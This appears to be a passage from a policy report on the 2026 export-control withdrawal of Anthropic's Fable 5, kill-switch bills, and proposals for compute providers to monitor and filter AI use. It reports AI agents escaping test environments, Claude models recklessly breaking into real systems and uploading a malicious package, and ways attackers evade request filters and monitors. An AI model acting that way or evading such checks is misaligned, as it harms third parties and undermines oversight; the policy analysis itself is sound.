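### What the clouds and gateways could decide

The companies that resold or routed Fable 5 had little choice but to withdraw it. By 9:26 p.m. on 12 June, AWS had told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the AWS notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service lost the models too. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant the same day.

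A cloud company that had checked the nationality of a customer's entire staff might have been able to serve that customer lawfully. But it would also have needed the developer's permission to offer the model, and Anthropic had asked AWS to cut off everyone.

Routers, which some companies call gateways, were even less able to resist. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. Looking for another way to reach Fable 5 could have been risky. Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that export-control obligations might also apply to companies whose tools sent requests to the models.

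Intermediaries could still affect how badly the withdrawal disrupted their customers. At Netlify, another gateway, requests to Fable 5 failed. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that users of its coding assistant got errors and had to choose another model manually. A gateway can avoid this by switching to a substitute automatically, but to serve models faithfully, it must tell the customer which model answered.

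Amazon had more influence than the other intermediaries because its research prompted the order. It is useful for resellers to test models, since they have the skill and access to do it. But Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude, so officials should have had someone independent check its findings before acting on them.

### Back after 19 days, with conditions

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the three clouds soon afterwards.

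*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models, along with computing power to test them.

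The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, and users get a notice. The classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 had become worse at programming and refused basic biology questions. Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that the model was the same but its classifiers had changed.

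### The same order against an open-weight model

Lutnick needed to write to only one company because Anthropic controlled every copy of Fable 5 that the public could use. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own copy of the weights but could not recall the others, so Commerce would have to write to every American host or publish a general rule. Hosts in other countries might ignore the order, and people who ran the model privately might never hear of it.

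The law would also be harder to use. Export rules exempt widely disseminated software. Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable 5, but it is a much better fit for a file anyone can download than for a model nobody outside the company can copy.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and published its weights on the 27th. Scientific American reports that K3 generally scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on Moonshot's benchmarks. Notebookcheck reports that K3 did not refuse to help build attack tools in tests. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were already trying to revive plans to restrict Chinese models.

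A ban on hosting K3 would still have some effect, because few people own a machine that can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even a four-bit copy takes up 1.4 terabytes. If every American host withdrew K3, most American customers would lose convenient access, but a foreign intelligence agency with its own processors could still run it. For an open-weight model, such an order mostly restricts ordinary users, who are not the people Lutnick's letter was about.

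### What an off switch is worth

A developer that can withdraw a model can also repair it for everyone. Anthropic built its new classifier in less than three weeks, and when Fable 5 returned, no user could go back to the old version. If someone found an equally serious fault in K3, Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but attackers could keep using the original. The ability to stop a model matters even more if the model gets out of control. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran soon introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

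The bill would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company that defied a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu argues that officials now have no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that they should restrict a model before they consider shutting it down.

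Under those triggers, the bypass of Fable 5 would not have justified an order, because nobody had reported any harm. But Commerce could still issue one under export law unless Congress also limited that power. The bill would not solve the problem of open weights either.

An off switch is also useful to an official who wants to punish a company or help its competitor. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this made some people suspect the order was targeting Anthropic. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But they lifted the order once Anthropic had dealt with the bypass, which suggests that security was at least part of their motive.

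The order harmed people outside the dispute. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, argues that it hurt those using the models to defend against cyberattacks. European lawmakers took the shutdown as proof that the EU needed its own AI. Open-weight models give customers some protection against this kind of order, but nobody can withdraw those models when that is justified. For the few models that could do exceptional damage, keeping the power to shut them down seems worth the risk that it will be misused, provided the law makes such misuse difficult. For a weaker model such as Kimi K2.7, protection against a shutdown is probably more important than being able to withdraw it.

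### Where neutrality would have made a difference

A duty to serve would not have kept Fable 5 online, because common carriers must obey the law and net neutrality rules protected only lawful traffic. Anthropic also cut off all its customers, so it did not favor some over others.

A legal duty to serve could have mattered before the letter arrived, when officials were only asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic could have replied that it needed a formal order, which a court could review. OpenAI could have given the same answer later in June, when the government asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. It complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal.

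But a strict duty would also stop developers from releasing a powerful model gradually. Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to organisations that could use them to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. A sensible duty would permit this if the developer published its criteria and applied them to every applicant. It could also require equal treatment when access to a model is restored, so that a provider could not restore its own products first without a technical reason.

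### Limits on the next order

Commerce could have published a short explanation without revealing how the bypass worked. Commerce needed to say what danger it saw, whether it had tested similar models, and what Anthropic had to do to end the order. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for most of this on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. Independent testers could examine the sensitive details in confidence.

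A common measure of severity would make such explanations easier to compare. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score very low on added capability. The government could start from this scale, but should not adopt it unchanged, because the companies writing it are ones the government regulates.

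An emergency order should also expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. In June, such a deadline would have forced them to justify keeping Fable 5 offline on the day they released Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

No court ruled on the June order, so the legal questions remain open. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Kessler told Congress that his bureau still has "tools at our disposal" to limit how models spread. Judges should be able to rule on an order even after the government withdraws it, and customers should be able to bring the case, because the provider may have reasons not to sue. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares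 to the public and that open hostility with the government could have interfered with the sale.

As with the suspension of a single account, advance notice isn't always safe. But as soon as access ends, customers should get an explanation, the name of the closest substitute, and a refund for what they can no longer use. Officials could often avoid a complete shutdown by restricting only the dangerous use. Fable 5 was already sending suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 when the letter arrived, and the government eventually accepted a stricter version of this arrangement.

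## Proposals to make compute providers enforce AI rules

No single company controls an open-weight model the way Anthropic controlled Fable 5. The firms that own the processors come closest to having that control, and some researchers want the law to give them a permanent role in enforcing AI rules, which is roughly the opposite of neutral carriage.

Supporters of these proposals argue that because few people own enough processors to run the largest models, a government could supervise a fairly small number of compute providers much more easily than every AI user. These companies already know who pays them, and they can cut off a customer in minutes.

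The case for making compute providers enforce rules is strongest for open-weight models stripped of their safeguards. Asking how to make a virus spread more easily is often lawful, so a host required to serve every lawful use could not refuse to answer, even though its refusal may be the only safeguard left. One answer to such a question could do more damage than thousands of mistaken refusals. Relying on hosts to enforce rules voluntarily is risky, because a host that keeps no logs has a simpler defence if someone sues it.

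### Four jobs for compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give the fullest version of the proposal. They compare compute providers with banks and airlines, which already check identities, keep records and turn some customers away because governments require it. Compute providers would have four jobs:

- securing: protecting developers' weights and training data from thieves
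- record keeping: tracking who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards
- verifying: checking that customers are who they say they are, and that their work matches what they told regulators
- enforcing: slowing, pausing or cutting off customers who break the rules

Telephone companies guard their exchanges and keep billing records, so a common carrier could also secure its infrastructure and keep records. It could enforce rules only if they came from the law. Heim and colleagues would also encourage providers to write safety conditions into their own terms of service, which gives providers a lot of discretion.

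The proposal is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns the few companies that build or run the most advanced models and leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models. It therefore deals mainly with companies that rent out processors, not hosts that charge by the token. Heim and colleagues say the same methods could help a government regulate hosts as well, but they did not work out how.

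### What a provider can learn without reading anything

A compute provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done. In 2024, training a frontier model took tens of thousands of chips, so very few customers could have attempted it.

Data from power meters and network equipment can further help distinguish training a model from serving it to the public. During a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and make little use of the internet, while a cluster serving the public sends and receives traffic all day. Compute providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect such data to tune their services.

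Researchers have trained software to recognise types of work from these signals, and one system was right 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and investigating only when the signals don't match the declaration.

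None of these signals shows which model is running or what people have asked it. A company that rents out processors can close an account, but it cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. It could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a ban on models helping people make poisons. An inference host handles the prompts, so it can enforce that ban, but it also faces a privacy problem that Heim and colleagues largely avoided.

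### Customer checks and the chip-access rule

President Biden moved American law towards this plan in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The Commerce Department also proposed that these companies verify the identity of every foreign customer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export law has since brought back customer checks. According to Baker McKenzie, the Commerce Department has considered sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case since January 2026, provided the exporter meets conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security treats a company with a Chinese parent as Chinese wherever it operates, so supplying it with advanced chips requires a licence (BIS, 2026).

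Such a company could still rent the chips, because the bureau did not count remote use of them as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau already held this view of software and extended it to computing power. A Chinese developer that could not buy chips for a site in Malaysia could log in from Beijing and use a Malaysian data centre's chips.

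A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips to run their recommendation systems. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading chip controls through third countries.

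Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.

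The rule requires data centres to check customers and refuse some of them, but not to read the content customers process. It mostly depends on who the customer is, and use matters mainly for the recommendation-system exception. The rule is also better suited to restricting training than inference. A data centre could rent about 760 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence. That is far too few to train a frontier model quickly, but they have enough memory for about thirty copies of Kimi K3 at four-bit precision, which could serve many users.

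### Why inference is harder to govern than training

A company that trains a frontier model rents thousands of chips for months, so the provider has time to investigate the company. Ansari points out that inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. Checking each customer as thoroughly as a bank checks a large depositor would cost more than most customers spend.

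Splitting up the work is also much easier for inference than for training. A developer could try to hide a training run by dividing it among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each generation of models needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the reporting threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it. This is a good answer for training but not for inference, because a dangerous question takes seconds to process and a user can spread such questions across ten accounts at no extra cost.

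Resellers make it harder for a host to identify users. When a request comes through a router, the host's customer is the router, and the person who wrote the request may be two or three companies away. The host can respond to misuse by cutting off the router, which punishes everyone who uses it, or by asking the router to find the person responsible. Customer checks would therefore have to apply to routers and app makers as well as hosts.

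The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is at inference. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but a model can make up for less training by reasoning longer or attempting a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations needs only 10²⁴ with enough extra computation during inference. Ansari compares the threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain, none of which imposes duties on inference.

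Governments could instead use Ansari's twenty mechanisms. Fifteen of them, including usage records, account checks, output filters and rate limits, already have a commercial basis. But the same tool can differ greatly between companies. AWS sells a filter that customers configure, whereas OpenAI offers a free moderation service that an app has to call separately. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore give the public quite different protection at each company.

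The ratings are much worse when the company running the model is the problem. Against a host with the resources of a state, Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and none fully adequate, because such a host can run its own machines and switch the controls off. The taxonomy is a better guide to which tools exist than to how well they work, because he relied mainly on companies' documentation, and a second rater who checked seven of the mechanisms agreed with his ratings of five.

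Rules are also harder to enforce on open-weight models because customers can switch hosts, run the model at home, or use a network such as Petals, which divides a single request among many people's computers. On such a network, there may be no single company that holds the whole exchange and could refuse it.

### Harm that no customer asked for

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can do harm that its customer never requested, whereas common carrier law assumes that harm on the line comes from the people using it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public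 software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Suppose an open-weight model did the same on an independent host's machines. Those machines would process the testers' instructions, the model's commands, the results of those commands, and the model's full reasoning, which some developers of closed models show customers only in summary. If the model wrote that its target looked real, an automatic monitor could detect that. But Ansari warns that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

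A filter for malicious customers would probably have missed the problem, because the customers were honest. The host would also have had trouble telling a mock target from a real one, because an agent's tools often run on the customer's computers. In that case, the host would see the address a command was aimed at but not the machine at that address.

The host could still have stopped the agent. An agent sends the result of each action back to the model before taking the next, so a host can halt it by withholding the model's answer. The host could also check the addresses in the model's commands against public records, and pause a supposed simulation if it reached a real company. If the tools ran on rented machines, the machines' owner could more simply block all outgoing connections for any test the customer had declared isolated, without reading any prompts.

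Supporters of neutrality could accept these measures because a host can apply them without judging what the customer is trying to do. The testers would have welcomed the interruption. Even Wu's original proposal for network neutrality let access providers restrict an application that harmed other users. But hosts should not let customers switch off every such safeguard, because the owner of a system that an agent attacks is not the host's customer.

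### Why most alarms are false

A host that looks for deliberate misuse has a different problem, which is that misuse is rare. If a host handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are seriously harmful, a filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful requests a day and about 10,000 others.

*harmful requests flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95*

*harmless requests flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000*

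The filter flags about 10,095 requests, of which 95, or fewer than 1%, are harmful. If a person spent three minutes on each flagged request, the host would need about 63 full-time reviewers every day.

A slower automatic check could sort the flagged requests before anyone reads them. If it kept 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others, about 286 requests would remain, about 86 of them harmful, and two reviewers could handle all 286. But the host would miss 14 harmful requests a day instead of five. The gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first.

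Another approach is to screen fewer subjects. Suppose the host screened only the 100,000 daily requests about subjects such as dangerous viruses and breaking into computers, and these included 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The original filter would then flag about 186 requests, 86 of them harmful. It would probably do worse in practice, because honest questions on these subjects look more like dangerous ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest questions, the harmful share of flagged requests would fall from 46% to 8%.

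Account history can help even more. Suppose a million honest accounts each send ten requests a day, and ten malicious accounts each send ten harmful requests a day. If the host investigates only accounts with at least three flags in a day, it would catch practically all the malicious accounts and investigate an honest one by chance about once every eight days.

| Method | Flagged each day | Actually harmful | Share |
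|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 10,095 requests | 95 | 0.9% |
| Filter and second check | 286 requests | 86 | 30% |
| Filter on dangerous subjects only | 186 requests | 86 | 46% |
| At least three flags per account | About 10 accounts | 10 | Nearly all |

But honest accounts can set off alarms because of their work as well as by chance. A toxicology laboratory may do so every day. If 100 laboratories and security firms each received three flags, they would outnumber the malicious accounts ten to one, so the host would need to vet such customers in advance. An attacker who knew the rule could evade it by sending one request from each of 100 accounts. A router that sent all its users' requests through one account would almost certainly be flagged every day.

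How accurate a filter must be depends on what the provider does with flagged requests. Blocking them all in the example would stop about one honest request in a thousand, and sending them to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would inconvenience customers even less. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible because more than 99% of the flags are wrong, and reporting those customers to the police would be worse.

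Published cases suggest that following accounts over time catches serious misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to target about thirty organisations. The attackers had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing, so a filter that judged each request separately could easily have missed the attack. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the organisations, but the group had already broken into a few. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules.

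These are real successes, but the companies chose which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many they missed. Both companies were monitoring models that only they and their partners could run. An independent host would see only part of what an attacker did across several hosts, and might not have the staff to investigate.

### When the host cannot read the request

Private inference runs a model on sealed hardware, so the host cannot read the prompts and most of this monitoring becomes impossible. Miller describes the process:

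1. The provider publishes its code and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The hardware signs a certificate that identifies the program it is running.
3. The customer's software checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint, then sends the prompt encrypted.
4. The program decrypts the prompt inside the protected machine, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell private inference, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference too. The market is still small. By Miller's count, such providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day.

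The protection has also failed in practice. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI by exploiting a flaw in the company's own software and a control route that had no password. The hardware worked as designed, but the program inside it was vulnerable. A company called teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July and had noted the missing password, but did not spot how an attacker could exploit it.

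At Venice, the key used to encrypt each answer was itself sent unencrypted, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed this flaw. Private inference may therefore be less private than customers expect, although it should improve.

A host can offer private inference and still filter prompts. The program inside the protected machine reads every prompt, so it could include a filter that blocks dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone outside. The certificate would show customers that this filter, and no other, was running. The filter could also count how many times an account had triggered it and release only the total.

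However, customers can check the filter only if its code is public, and an attacker could then practise evading a copy. Human review would also require the machine to release some prompts, which breaks the privacy promised to their senders. A host could reasonably offer full secrecy for weaker models and require a built-in filter for the few that could do exceptional damage.

### Should private companies do this work?

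Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection by noting that their plan covers a handful of large companies and mostly uses billing data. That answer does not apply to inference, where the customer may be a woman asking about her illness or a lawyer preparing a case. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting. People other than the host's reviewers can also get access to stored prompts, as in the leaks that Dragos found. As another example of outside access to stored data, Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

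Hosts could reduce the danger by storing only the requests they flag, and only for a short, published period, but they would then have less of the account history that makes alarms reliable.

Pressure on other governments could make it harder for customers to avoid the rules by moving to countries with looser ones. Heim and colleagues accept that one country acting alone might drive business and dangerous projects abroad, so they suggest selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their compute providers. The November rule applies similar pressure, since BIS says it will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Such pressure could work while the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, but it would do little about models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

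The rules could also strengthen the largest cloud companies, which can most easily afford reviewers and lawyers. Some of these companies have a conflict of interest because they build their own models or have invested in the developers they would supervise. Heim and colleagues recommend outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers. Enforcement through private companies would therefore still need a capable public regulator, though the regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

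The most serious objection is that companies would do police work without the duties that bind the police. Police usually need a warrant to read private messages, and a suspect can challenge the evidence in court, whereas a host can read prompts because its terms allow it and close an account without proving anything. American law has dealt with part of this problem for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online companies to report what they find but not to search for it. If the law forced them to search, courts might treat them as agents of the government, and defendants could try to have the evidence excluded.

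Lawmakers could use the same division for inference. Hosts would have to report clear evidence of a planned attack if they came across it, but screening would stay voluntary for most models. For the most dangerous models, a law could require hosts to block a short list of requests automatically, without reporting the sender. Investigators would need a court's permission to identify the sender of a blocked request, as they generally do to listen to a telephone call.
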